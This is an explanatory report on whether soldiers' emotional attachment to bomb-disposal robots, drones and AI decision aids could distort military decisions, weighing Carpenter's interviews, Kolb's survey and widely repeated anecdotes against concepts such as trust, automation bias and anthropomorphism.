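# Operator attachment to machines as a risk factor in military human-AI teaming

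## What is operator attachment, and how could it affect a military decision?

Operator attachment is a person's emotional bond with a particular machine they operate or work beside. An attached operator cares about the machine's loss or damage for reasons beyond its usefulness. Journalists began to report such bonds during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where American troops used small robots against roadside bombs. Researchers have since asked whether these bonds could distort life-or-death decisions.

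In the best-known case, from January 2005, a US Navy technician in explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), the military trade of finding and disarming bombs, brought a box to a robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad. It held the remains of a robot he had named Scooby-Doo, which a bomb had blown to pieces. *Soldier and Robot Interaction in Combat Environments* (Kolb, 2012) retells the story from a 2007 article by the journalist Joel Garreau. Master Sergeant Ted Bogosh, who headed the shop, recalled that the biggest surviving piece was the camera head, a few inches across. The robot's battle record was painted on its side. Bogosh explained that the robot was beyond repair and offered a new one, but the technician, a veteran of the trade, was visibly upset and wanted Scooby-Doo back.

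Other versions differ in the details. Engadget's *Soldiers bond with bots on battlefield* (2006), relaying a Reuters report, credited the robot with 35 successful missions and quoted its operator's plea, "Please fix Scooby Doo, because he saved my life." The source was Colin Angle, chief executive of the manufacturer, iRobot, speaking at a technology conference. Angle had a commercial interest in the story because, according to the NZ Herald, the company hoped to build a machine that would inspire similar feelings in civilians. Gizmodo later put the tally at 19 missions. The discrepancy matters less than what Kolb's retelling leaves out. It ends at the repair counter, so the reader never learns whether the technician took the new robot out the next day and used it exactly as he had used the old one.

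### The machines

Scooby-Doo was a PackBot, a 60-pound ground robot on treads with cameras and a gripping arm. *Excerpt from the Book*, a passage from Peter Singer's book on robots and war, reports that US forces had no robotic units on the ground when they entered Iraq in 2003, 150 by the end of 2004 and 2,400 a year later. Most ground robots of that generation were tele-operated, meaning a person steered them from a distance and watched through their sensors. According to Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, the main reason for having them is to put distance between the technician and the bomb.

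Drones are the flying counterpart, and they vary far more. Kolb's examples range from the hand-launched Raven, which stays up for 80 minutes, to the Grey Eagle, which can fly for 36 hours and carry missiles. Some drones follow a programmed route without anyone at the controls.

AI decision-support systems are software that analyses information and recommends options, which a person may accept or reject. Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, lists digital assistants for commanders among the coming uses of military AI, including face and voice recognition meant to interpret an enemy's intentions. Military writers use "human-machine teaming" for work organised so that people and partly autonomous machines share a task.

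A finding about operators' attachment to one kind of machine may not apply to another, even where the operators' feelings are the same, because machines differ in whether they can be physically lost and whether they give advice. A tele-operated robot can be destroyed by a bomb, but it doesn't advise its operator. Decision-support software does give advice, and it has no body that anyone could try to rescue. An enemy can shoot down a drone, and the drone's software may also choose a route or point out a target.

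### What counts as attachment

Researchers use the term *attachment* loosely, as Shu, Lai and He (2026) note in *Human-AI attachment*. They define attachment to AI as a one-way bond that grows out of direct interaction. *Attachment to robots and therapeutic efficiency in mental health* describes a psychological or emotional bond that goes beyond liking. Some scholars want to keep to the strict sense from the psychology of human relationships, in which a person seeks out the attachment figure when distressed, draws comfort and security from it, and suffers on separation. The technician with the box might well not meet that definition, since nothing in the story suggests that he turned to a PackBot for comfort. The broader sense, in which the loss hurts more than the loss of a tool would, fits the military cases better.

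Attachment in the broader sense can take different forms. Carpenter cites press accounts of EOD personnel who treated a robot as a pet, a teammate or an extension of themselves. Losing a robot seen as an extension of oneself is presumably more like losing the use of a hand than losing a friend.

With software, it is also often unclear what the "particular machine" would be. Shu and colleagues think that people become attached to an AI system in the abstract, whereas they become attached to other people as specific individuals. The nearest equivalent of a wrecked robot is perhaps a service that goes offline. Shu and colleagues cite grief among users of the chatbot Replika when they could not reach it.

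A name on a robot is weak evidence of any of this. Naming is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, and Carpenter points out that people also name cars, boats, rifles and tanks. A robot with a name, a character or other humanlike cues is a personified robot, whether the cues come from its designers, from experimenters or from the soldiers who use it. A squad can personify a robot as a joke and shrug when it blows up. (Why people anthropomorphise at all, and when this turns into a bond, is a separate matter with its own theories.)

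Attachment is also easy to confuse with several other reasons for treating a machine well or doing as it recommends.

Trust is the closest of these concepts to attachment. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when they are vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. A technician can trust a new PackBot because the model has a good record, yet feel nothing for it, and can be fond of an old robot they don't trust because its arm jams. The two overlap, however, because Lee and See hold that trust rests partly on feeling and partly on analysis, so a questionnaire about trust may also pick up some affection.

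Reliance is the behaviour of using a machine or doing what it recommends. In Lee and See's account, a person's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes their intention to rely on it, but other factors can affect whether they act on that intention. An operator who trusts an automated function may leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a team facing a bomb in the road with only one robot may have to use that robot even if they have little trust in it.

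Habit doesn't require trust or affection. *Pro-environmental habits* quotes the psychologist Verplanken, who defines habits as automatic responses to specific cues, acquired by repeating a behaviour in stable surroundings. According to *Creatures of habit*, repetition shifts control of the behaviour from a person's beliefs and intentions to the cues, as when getting into a car prompts someone to put on the seat belt. *Deciding with the machine* gives the example of a nurse who, after weeks of false alarms, dismisses the night's third sepsis alert by reflex. An operator who always loads the same robot may also be acting out of habit.

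A machine also has replacement value, meaning the expense, delay and added danger that its loss brings to the unit, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Singer's excerpt gives the cost of one destroyed robot as $150,000. Delay can matter more than money, as in a puzzle that Kolb heard in 2010 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Enemy fighters are hiding in a cave in Afghanistan, and a squad leader must send in either the squad's robot or a private. The robot, "Sergeant Battlebot", has been with the squad for six months and has disarmed more than two dozen bombs. The private is careless and everybody dislikes him. A new robot would take more than 60 days to arrive, while a new private would take less than 24 hours.

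A leader who sends the private instead of the robot may be attached to the robot. He may also be worried that his soldiers would have to approach bombs themselves during the two months without one, or he may want to be rid of the private. Kolb reports that the prevailing view in the military is that a human life always outweighs equipment, and by that standard the choice is wrong whatever the motive. The motive still matters for choosing a remedy, because spare robots would help with the delay but wouldn't make a leader less attached to the robot.

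### Errors in relying on a machine

Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe users who grow less vigilant and, in severe cases, prefer the system's recommendation to evidence that contradicts it. An older formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describes people using the automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

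The shortcut leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted because people accepted a faulty accounting system's figures over substantial contrary evidence. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert, as when the novice nurse in *Deciding with the machine* puts off reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. Affection is an unlikely explanation for either case, since people can believe a system without being attached to it.

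People also err in the opposite direction, rejecting automated advice even where it is at least as reliable as the alternative. This is called algorithm aversion, a term that *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) traces to a 2015 paper on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also describes the contrary tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Which tendency people show depends on the context, so neither is a fixed trait.

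Ideally, an operator's trust would instead be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that good trust is also specific, so an operator might rightly trust a robot's camera but not its arm. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test for appropriate trust by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it.

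How often an operator accepts a machine's advice can, however, be a misleading measure of whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose that software classifies 100 vehicles as hostile or harmless and gets 90 right. An operator who accepts every answer makes ten errors. A second operator, who knows the accuracy figure, rejects ten answers, all of them correct. This operator's 90% rate of agreement matches the software's accuracy, but they make twenty errors by accepting the ten wrong answers and rejecting ten right ones. Raees and Papangelis call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Under the definition they adopt, appropriate reliance requires a person to tell good advice from bad in each case and act on the difference.

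### Protecting, deferring, not overriding

Attachment could show itself in a military decision in three ways.

An operator who is attached to a machine might try to protect it, for example by rescuing it under fire. The Oklahoma Gazette repeated a story Singer told an interviewer about a soldier who braved 160 feet of enemy machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. The story is second-hand and leaves out any other reasons the soldier had, but it illustrates the concern. An operator might also keep a robot back from the job it exists to do, so that a person goes instead. Kolb feared something similar when he wrote that robots which soldiers regard as valued members of the team might not "be utilized as intended". Attachment could also harm people outside the unit. Johnson suggests that soldiers might come to see their AI "teammates" as deserving more protection and care than their human adversary.

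An operator might defer to the machine instead of using their own judgment. This does harm only when the machine's recommendation is worse than the operator's judgment would have been.

An operator might also hold back from an override, a human decision to reject, stop or reverse what a machine recommends or does. The machine is often already acting in these cases, so an error continues if the person does nothing. Lee and See give two civilian examples: pilots who did not take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned.

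An operator who cares about a machine has a reason to protect it from harm. Attachment leads less directly to deference, because caring about a machine is no reason to think its output is correct. Attachment would first have to raise the operator's trust above what the machine's performance justifies, or make disagreeing with it feel like a slight. It might even make overrides more frequent. For example, an operator who is fond of a drone could take over the controls because its software has chosen a route that puts the drone in danger.

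### When attachment would count as a risk factor

The term *risk factor* comes from medicine, where it can mean something that predicts harm or something that explains it. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, separate the two because a factor may help to identify who is in danger without causing the danger. Kraemer, Kazdin and Offord (1997) likewise distinguish a marker of risk from a causal risk factor, and insist that evidence, rather than hypothesis or belief, must settle which one a factor is.

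Attachment is a causal risk factor in military work only if operators become attached to their machines, the attachment changes their decisions, and the changed decisions lead to more deaths, injuries or failed missions than the decisions the same operators would otherwise have made.

Evidence that operators bond with robots does not show that the bond changes their decisions. People often act against their feelings, and soldiers train to do so. The Scooby-Doo story supports either view. The robot's owner had named it, kept its battle record on its side and mourned it, yet a bomb destroyed the robot while it was doing the work it was for. The owner also refused a replacement, which was dangerous if it meant approaching the next bomb without a robot, but the refusal may have been brief. Carpenter wrote only that attachment "may impact operator decision-making", and her interviews with EOD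 personnel began with that as an open question. Kolb's survey likewise had to ask about both soldiers' feelings and their willingness to sacrifice the robot.

Attachment can also change an operator's choice without making it worse. An operator who drives a favourite robot with extra care may keep it working for the next mission, which is valuable when a replacement takes 60 days to arrive. Greater deference to a machine that outperforms its operator prevents errors. To show harm, a researcher has to compare results with and without the attachment, which cannot be done by counting rescued robots or accepted recommendations.

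As a hypothetical example, if half of all operators were attached, the bond changed an important decision for one in ten of those, and one in five of the changed decisions did harm, then attachment would have harmed the outcome for one operator in a hundred. In a large enough force, that might still be worth preventing. But the news stories bear on how many operators are attached, and we can infer very little from that about how often attachment does harm.

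A bad outcome is not good evidence of attachment either, since automation bias and habit can each cause one without it. The possible causes also tend to grow together. By the time a robot has survived 35 missions, its operator may have grown fond of it, but has also come to trust it and use it routinely, and the unit has learned its value. If the operator later takes a risk to save it, attachment may be the cause, or it may only be a sign of the robot's long and successful service. If it is only a sign, forbidding soldiers to name their robots will not change the risks they take.

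## Do soldiers become attached to their robots?

Some soldiers grow fond of the robots they work with, and a few are very upset to lose one, but most describe a robot as a tool. The best evidence comes from two American doctoral dissertations, both based on answers collected in 2011. Carpenter interviewed 23 EOD personnel at length, and Kolb gave several hundred soldiers an online multiple-choice survey. Journalists took Carpenter's work to mean that soldiers love their robots, while Kolb concluded that soldiers showed "little to no proclivity to bond", but the answers in the two studies are much more alike than these accounts suggest.

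### What the bomb technicians said

Carpenter found her interviewees through Facebook and LinkedIn groups, fliers, and mainly technicians who referred her to colleagues. The 22 men and one woman had served in the military for an average of 13 years, and all had used ground robots in the field. Each completed a short questionnaire and then talked for about 40 minutes, over Skype or in a coffee shop. Carpenter and a fellow doctoral student coded the transcripts independently, and two serving EOD technicians checked her interpretation.

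When she asked them to define a robot, they all used a word like tool, device or machine. Several dismissed the idea of emotional attachment. Aaron, an Army sergeant (all names are pseudonyms), said the most common feelings towards a robot were anger and frustration. His robots kept losing their radio link, and sometimes one would start spinning in circles on its way to a bomb.

Many of the explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) personnel Carpenter interviewed for her dissertation named their robots, and some talked to them. Brady's team called its robot Elly, and he would say "C'mon honey" while it took explosives apart. Wade called his Fido because he looked after it like a dog. Connor's team voted on names, and its youngest member chose Danielle for the robot he slept beside in the truck. Even the robots' names are pseudonyms, because EOD is a small trade and a robot's real name could have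 identified its operator, as Carpenter explained to Holland Michel in *The Professor of Robot Love*.

It is hard to tell how much feeling lay behind the names. Connor described them as a way to be funny and keep morale up. Jed, a Navy senior chief, compared two of his teams and recalled that only the younger one, which had more pranksters, named its robots. Carpenter judged that the interviewees treated robots as people or pets knowingly and playfully, generally without much emotional investment.

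Their reactions to losing a robot are more telling. Jed remembered being angry when a bomb destroyed his, partly because he was now one step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. He was also a little melancholy about a machine that had "given its life", and glad that the bomb had hit the robot instead of a person. "Poor little fella," he added. Much of this is about replacement value, but the melancholy is a mild form of attachment. Ben, an Air Force staff sergeant, also described a sense of loss, though he insisted it was nowhere near what he would feel if a friend were wounded.

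Other interviewees described the robot as part of themselves. David called it an extension of his hands, and Simon, a Marine, said you could tell who was driving a robot from the way it worked. Armstrong reports in the university's press release about the study, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, that mechanical faults frustrated some operators because they felt the faults reflected badly on them. University of Washington Magazine explains that when a robot breaks down, the team leader, not the operator, usually has to put on the bomb suit. An operator's distress over a failing robot may therefore come from concern for a colleague as well as pride.

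Carpenter also asked the technicians whether danger to a robot had ever affected their decisions, and she reports that it had not. They reasoned that sparing a robot could mean sending a person instead. Rashad, an Army staff sergeant, said that teams use robots "because they're expendable".

Brady's answer was less clear-cut than Carpenter's summary. When she asked whether a threat to the robot had ever affected his decisions, he said "yes and no". He would much rather lose a robot than a person, and he didn't think he would miss any particular robot, because the team had spares. But each robot had its quirks, and after four months with one he did not want to have to learn another. This reluctance to lose a particular machine doesn't require affection, because a familiar robot is easier to drive well.

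Carpenter was still worried, although she acknowledged in the dissertation that she had less information about whether operators' bonds with robots influenced their decisions. In the press release she said categorically, "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." Armstrong reports in the same release that the soldiers had told Carpenter the opposite, and the interviews don't support such a definite claim. Her statement works better as a forecast about future robots, because she was thinking of the more humanlike and animal-like machines the military was developing, and of an operator who might hesitate to send one into danger.

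However, Carpenter had good reason not to take the denials entirely at face value. A technician who admitted to holding back a robot would be telling a researcher, whom another colleague may have sent, that he had put a colleague at risk. The sample is also too small to rule out a rare effect. Even if she had picked her 23 technicians at random and none had ever let attachment sway a decision, the share of all technicians who had could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. She didn't pick them at random, and she wrote that her findings indicate relationships, not certainties.

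Armstrong mentions that Carpenter was turning the dissertation into a book. Where the book draws on the same 23 interviews, it can add detail and interpretation, but not a second test of what the technicians said.

### What the survey counted

Kolb hypothesised that soldiers bond with robots, that they bond more strongly with ground robots than with drones, and that combat makes the bond more intense. He advertised his survey on the home page of the Army's web portal, emailed contacts who worked with robots, and kept the survey open from 13 to 30 September 2011. It was opened by 815 people, and a little over 500 robot users answered the main questions. About six in ten of them worked mostly with drones and three in ten mostly with ground robots.

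| | All robot users | Mostly ground robots | Mostly drones | Attacked more than five times | No robot use in combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the robot | 34% | 42% | 26% | 45% | 23% |
| Gave it a rank | 6% | 9% | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| Gave it a medal or badge | 7% | 9% | 5% | 14% | 1% |
| "Not sorry at all" if it were destroyed | 40% | 42% | 39% | – | – |
| Very or extremely sad | 11% | 9% | 11% | – | – |

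Kolb had expected most users to have named their robots, but only a third had. Of the 172 names they gave him, 38 were ordinary human names and another 26 were Johnny 5, after the PackBot-like robot in the film *Short Circuit*. According to Armstrong's release, technicians usually name a robot after a celebrity or a current wife or girlfriend, but only 26 of Kolb's 172 names were women's. He also found that 58% of his whole sample had at some time named a car, truck, boat or weapon. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets every vehicle and weapon a person has ever had against their Army robots, but it gives no sign that soldiers are especially inclined to name robots.

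He then asked whether a robot should be treated as equipment or as a member of the team. Of the respondents, 64% chose equipment and 30% chose team member. The remaining 6% wrote in their own answers, most often some version of "both", which is roughly what Carpenter's interviewees had told her.

The answers about loss were more mixed than the headline figure. If the enemy destroyed their robot, 40% would be "not sorry at all", 31% would be slightly sad and 18% moderately sad, so a majority expected to feel something. One respondent believed he owed his life to about 30 robots that had been blown up in his place. He called each robot's "death" sad, but also in a way a happy event, because his team had survived.

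These feelings were much weaker than the ones soldiers had for each other. Kolb asked the same people how they would feel if a teammate were wounded. For the teammate they liked best, 81% would be very sad or completely devastated, and for the one they liked least, 41% would be. Only 11% would be very or extremely sad if their robot were completely destroyed.

Kolb also asked whether users would want a damaged robot repaired or replaced, a question he took from the Scooby-Doo story. About 69% chose repair. This does not necessarily show attachment to a particular machine, because several respondents commented that they would choose whichever option was cheaper for the Army, and another that he would choose the faster one.

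Users of ground robots in the survey were much more likely than drone users to have named their machine, a difference Kolb found statistically significant. They were also more likely to have given it a rank, yet they were no sadder at the thought of losing it. This comparison is the most useful part of the survey because it suggests that naming is a poor measure of attachment.

To find the soldiers most likely to be attached to their robots, Kolb looked for people who had named their robot, given it a rank and given it a medal or badge. Sixteen people, or 2.9% of robot users, had done all three. Half of them said they would be very or extremely sad to lose the robot, compared with 11% of all users, so this group did tend to have stronger feelings. But about 50 of the 58 users who said they would be that sad had not done all three. The 2.9% is therefore the share of users who enthusiastically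 personified their robots, not the share who were attached to them.

Kolb drew two further conclusions from the 16 that such a small group can't support. He suggested that strong bonding was more likely among drone users, since eight of the 16 mostly used drones and three mostly used ground robots. But his sample had about twice as many drone users to begin with. As a share of each group, the figures are 2.4% for drones and 1.9% for ground robots, which is no real difference. (Four of the others came from the 41 people who used both equally, a much higher rate, though again a handful of people.)

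He also suggested that a few soldiers might prefer their robot to a human being. Half of the 16 would be very or extremely sad to lose the robot, while 34% would be as upset by an injury to their least-liked teammate. Such a preference would matter for the puzzle of Sergeant Battlebot and the unpopular private, but the difference between the two figures is only about three people.

Combat made a larger difference. Among the 225 robot users who had come under enemy attack more than five times, 45% had named their robot and 14% had decorated it. Among those who had never used a robot in combat, the figures were 23% and 1%. Kolb thought it "a stretch" to say that intense combat strengthens these bonds, though he allowed that it might help them form. Other factors explain some of the gap. Soldiers most often decorated their robots with the Combat Action Badge, followed by the Purple Heart, and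 neither makes much sense as a joke or a tribute for a robot that has never left a training ground. Ground robots were also more common in combat than elsewhere, and their users named them more often anyway.

### How much weight the answers can bear

Carpenter and Kolb studied rather different people. Carpenter looked for long-term users of ground robots, and everyone she interviewed turned out to work in EOD. Only 57 of Kolb's respondents said they worked in EOD, and one in ten of his robot users had worked with a robot for less than a month. If attachment grows mainly through long service in dangerous places, the averages from a survey like Kolb's will hide it. Separate results for his 57 EOD respondents, more than twice as many people as Carpenter interviewed, would have been the best available check on what her technicians said, but Kolb instead divided his results by type of machine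 and by combat experience.

His respondents were also self-selected, which may have inflated the signs of affection. People who enjoy robots are presumably more likely to click on a link about them, and 80% of the users said they liked or loved working with one.

Another bias probably worked in the opposite direction. Kolb did not tell respondents what he was testing, but many guessed. Of the 326 people who left a comment, 43 stressed that robots are tools, and he suspected that many of these wanted to make clear that a robot is not the equal of a human. A respondent who guesses that the study is about soldiers' attachment to robots may well tick "not sorry at all". It's unclear which bias was larger, so the 11% could be too high or too low.

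Kolb's expectations are less of a concern, because he predicted that soldiers would bond with their robots and reported that most did not. Carpenter's method has the opposite weakness to his. An interviewer who keeps asking a soldier about a robot's name will hear more about feelings than the soldier might have volunteered, and Carpenter picked the quotations that best illustrated her themes. But an interview can show that a soldier is angry, sad and relieved all at once, which a five-point scale of sadness cannot.

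Both sets of answers date from 2011 and concern robots that were steered by a person or at most semi-autonomous. Half of the ground-robot users in Kolb's survey rated their robot "not at all intelligent", and many respondents commented that a robot was only as smart as its operator. One respondent expected soldiers to personalise their robots on a large scale once a robot could follow them like a dog. He may be right, and Carpenter had the same concern. The low rates of attachment in 2011 are weak evidence of whether soldiers would become attached to a robot that walks on four legs, navigates by itself or talks.

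Neither researcher watched anyone make a decision, which is the most serious limitation for the question of risk. Carpenter had no access to missions and relied on what technicians remembered and were willing to tell her. Kolb asked soldiers how they would feel after a robot was destroyed, but not what they would do to prevent it. He reports that in most cases they would not hesitate to let a robot be destroyed to save a life, but his evidence is remarks that respondents volunteered. One EOD technician, for example, wrote that he would much rather see his robot blown up than himself or a teammate.

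That choice is also the easiest one, because even a strongly attached operator should send the robot when the alternative is losing a friend. Attachment would be more likely to show in less clear-cut decisions, which neither study covers, such as whether to spend ten more minutes on an exposed road trying to free a stuck robot.

### Funerals, medals and a mine-clearing robot

Much of the public belief that soldiers love their robots rests on a few anecdotes, which look weaker when traced to their sources. The best-known concerns a funeral at Taji, an American base north of Baghdad. In September 2013, PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* brought Carpenter's study to a wide audience, and people began to trade robot stories on Reddit. The Daily Dot picked out a comment by a user called mastersterling. According to the comment, some soldiers the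 user had worked with lost a MARCBOT, a type of ground robot, and gave it a Purple Heart, a Bronze Star and a burial with a 21-gun salute. The user added that some people "got upset about it".

The story grew as others repeated it. The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* described more than one robot receiving medals and salutes. University of Washington Magazine quoted the comment but mistakenly placed Taji in Tajikistan. In González (2022), the robot is called Boomer, a bugler plays "Taps", and the mourners stand around an open grave in 114-degree heat. González dates the Bronze Star to 2013. The comment, as the press quoted it, contains no name, weather or date, and American combat units had left Iraq by the end of 2011, so 2013 is more likely the year of the comment than of the funeral. González may have had another source. Otherwise, the only evidence for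 the story is a few lines by an anonymous person who may not have been there.

The comment is also somewhat circular as evidence. Reports about Carpenter's study prompted it, and later articles printed it beside the study as if the two were independent. Holland Michel introduces his interview with Carpenter by crediting her study with discovering that soldiers "even fall in love with their robots". The closest thing to love in the interview is Connor's joke about the teammate who slept next to Danielle.

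Carpenter told Armstrong that interviewees had mentioned holding a funeral, so some sort of funeral probably did take place, but it is unclear how seriously they meant it. Ben told her about a friend in Iraq whose robot had been destroyed by a bomb. The next day a sign appeared at the base with the friend's name on it and the question "Why did you kill me?" In a similar story in University of Washington Magazine, a soldier loses a robot he has worked with for a long time and puts a sign on it that reads "why me". If both stories are about the same sign, retelling has changed a joke at the operator's expense into an expression of the operator's own grief.

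Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) mentions honorary promotions and "Purple Hearts" for robots, with the medal's name in quotation marks, six years before the Reddit comment. These awards must have been unofficial, since the real Purple Heart is for service members whom the enemy has wounded or killed. Kolb's survey is better evidence than any of the stories because it also counts soldiers who gave their robots no awards. About one robot user in fourteen had given a robot some decoration, and roughly 13 people in the whole survey named the Purple Heart.

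Soldiers can hold a ceremony for a destroyed robot and still use the next one. *The Hurt Blocker* (Macmillan, 2010) describes Gordon, a robot that went to Iraq in the summer of 2007 and came back in a box within three months. According to the article, soldiers named most such robots and sent many of the wrecks home draped in American flags, with letters explaining how they had been destroyed. Some of the article's information comes from staff of QinetiQ, which makes bomb-disposal robots and had good reason to like the story. But the soldier who wrote about Gordon ended by reporting that a replacement called Flash had arrived "to finish his job". He had evidently liked Gordon but was ready to send Flash to do the same kind of work.

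Only one of the well-known anecdotes shows a feeling for a robot openly changing a military decision, and it comes from a test. The robotics physicist Mark Tilden had built a many-legged robot that cleared mines by setting them off. Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* quotes an account in which the robot lost a leg with every mine, got up and carried on until it was dragging itself forward on its last leg. Tilden was delighted, but the Army colonel in charge could not bear to watch, called the test inhumane and ordered it stopped.

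The passage appears to come from the same 2007 article by Garreau that made Scooby-Doo famous. A 2008 blog post, *Army general shows compassion for robots*, places the test at Los Alamos and calls the colonel a general in its title. Neither version names him, dates the test, or includes his own account of why he stopped it.

Even if the story is accurate, it doesn't show the kind of attachment that matters for operators. Nothing in it suggests that the colonel had worked with the robot or would have missed it the following week. He seems to have felt pity for something that moved like a wounded animal, which a person can feel within minutes of first seeing a machine. Stopping the test also did little harm. Had a platoon been waiting to cross a real minefield behind the robot, he would have had to weigh his pity against his soldiers' lives.

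## What makes an operator grow attached to a machine?

The colonel who stopped the mine-clearing test apparently pitied a robot he had never worked with, while Scooby-Doo's operator mourned one he had taken on many missions. One explanation is unlikely to fit both reactions. Movement can make a machine seem alive even to someone who has never used it, but attachment to a particular machine probably requires experience with it, such as driving it for months, repairing it or surviving because of it.

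### Movement and automatic reactions

People read intentions into movement without trying. Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021), in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, point out that even simple geometric shapes can seem to flee, hide or try to capture something, purely because of how they move. Drivers likewise guess a stranger's mood from the way a car moves. A limping robot could arouse pity in the same way, before an onlooker has thought about what it is.

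If movement is the cause, people should feel more for a legged robot than for a tracked one, feel it at first sight, and feel just as much for any other robot with the same gait. This fits the colonel's reaction but not that of Scooby-Doo's operator, who didn't want a replacement even though it would presumably have moved in much the same way.

Cappuccio and colleagues call such a reaction implicit anthropomorphism, which means responding without reflection to a machine as if it were alive. Explicit anthropomorphism means saying or judging that the machine has feelings or intentions. A person can have either without the other. Someone may wince when a robot loses a leg while quite sure it feels nothing, and someone else may consider a program truly intelligent yet feel completely detached from it. This would explain how the bomb technicians Carpenter interviewed could define a robot as a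 tool and still feel melancholy when one blew up.

Interviews and surveys mostly pick up explicit anthropomorphism and can easily miss an automatic reaction that the soldier hasn't noticed. If a soldier's denial is compatible with implicit anthropomorphism, the denial isn't evidence against it, so researchers need to test behaviour. For example, they could measure whether operators take longer to send a robot towards a bomb when it limps than when it rolls.

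Cappuccio and colleagues, in a philosophical paper that includes no such test, predict that implicit reactions will matter in "hot" scenarios, which are fast and dangerous and force people to act on what they perceive. They expect little effect on someone analysing information at a desk.

### The three-factor theory

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise some things and not others.

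The first factor is knowledge. People know much more about being human than about being a robot, so they use what they know about humans to guess at what a robot is like. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research relevant to children's use of voice assistants, says that this knowledge of humans comes both from a person's own experience and from what they have learned about other people. The second factor is the wish to understand and predict what is going on, which psychologists call effectance motivation. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for company and approval, which is stronger in people who lack them.

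Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, applies the theory to soldiers, though he describes much of his discussion as conceptual and speculative. He expects soldiers to anthropomorphise machine-learning systems especially readily, because the systems' workings are obscure and soldiers have strong reasons to understand them. He also expects the tendency to be strongest where survival depends on the team's cohesion and where people feel isolated. These last two conditions don't often occur together. Isolation should affect members of a bomb-disposal team who live and work together less than it affects someone who operates a machine alone.

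The theory explains anthropomorphism, but attachment requires something more. When Aaron's robot spun in circles on its way to a bomb, he had good reason to wonder what it was doing, but he reported feeling anger and frustration. The knowledge factor may even work against attachment over time. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) suggests that people may attribute fewer human qualities to robots as they learn how the machines work. If so, a veteran technician should anthropomorphise a robot less than a recruit does, even though the veteran has the long history with it that could make its loss hurt.

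### Seeing a mind

Believing that a machine has a mind would lead to attachment more directly, because harm to something that can suffer matters whether or not it is useful. Phillips and de Visser report earlier findings that people attribute emotions, social understanding and moral judgment to robots based on facial features alone. People associate arms, hands and legs more closely with a robot's ability to physically act on the world.

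Based on these findings, people should see a PackBot, which has a gripping arm and only a camera for a head, as able to do things but not as able to suffer. This is consistent with Kolb's survey, in which many ground-robot users had a low opinion of their robots' intelligence. Perceived minds therefore probably explain little of the fondness soldiers felt for robots in Iraq, though they could explain more when a robot has a face or a voice. But people can still attribute human traits to a machine that nobody designed to look human, which Phillips and de Visser call "emergent" anthropomorphism.

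### The robot as part of oneself

Several of Carpenter's interviewees described their robot as an extension of their own body. In *Perspectives on agency*, Takayama (2011) distinguishes how a robot seems in the moment from what a person believes on reflection. Someone who steers a small robot around the house may feel that it is part of them while knowing that it isn't. Takayama compares this to demonstrations in which people experience a rubber hand as their own.

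If this explanation is right, attachment should grow with hours at the controls and fade as the operator gets used to another robot. Brady's reluctance to switch robots fits, though convenience would explain it too. *Self extension into robots* (Groom, 2010) reports an experiment with 96 people in which a robot's autonomy promoted self-extension, although one would expect the feeling to be strongest for a robot that the operator steers directly. A single experiment can't settle what happens over a long deployment, but it is a reason not to assume that operators will feel more separate from robots that steer themselves.

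Identifying with a robot may also have benefits. *Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams Collaborating with Embodied Physical Action* (You and Robert, 2017) studied 57 teams that worked with robots. Teams grew more attached to their robots when they identified with the robots or with the team itself, and the more attached teams performed better. Attachment may improve performance, but teams may also grow fonder of their robots because they are doing well.

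### Maintenance, gratitude and danger

Looking after a machine can create a bond too. Earlier work cited by You and Robert suggests that people become more attached to technology they have built or altered. Repairing a robot, charging it and cleaning mud off its tracks may have a similar effect. Wade and his robot Fido are an example. If so, a mechanic should be more attached to a robot than the officer who decides where it goes, and soldiers should feel much the same about the trucks and rifles they maintain. But people also take better care of things they already like, so the fondness may come first.

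Gratitude has a different pattern because it can arise in a single afternoon. *Ctrl+Alt+Grieve*, an opinion essay about military AI, suggests that soldiers may grieve for a system they credit with spotting a threat or protecting their unit. The essay offers no data, but Scooby-Doo's operator reportedly gave the same reason for wanting his robot back. If gratitude is the cause, attachment should increase sharply after a narrow escape and be directed at the machine that was there. Gratitude wouldn't necessarily make an operator protective of the machine. One of Kolb's respondents was apparently grateful to bomb robots because they were blown up in his place.

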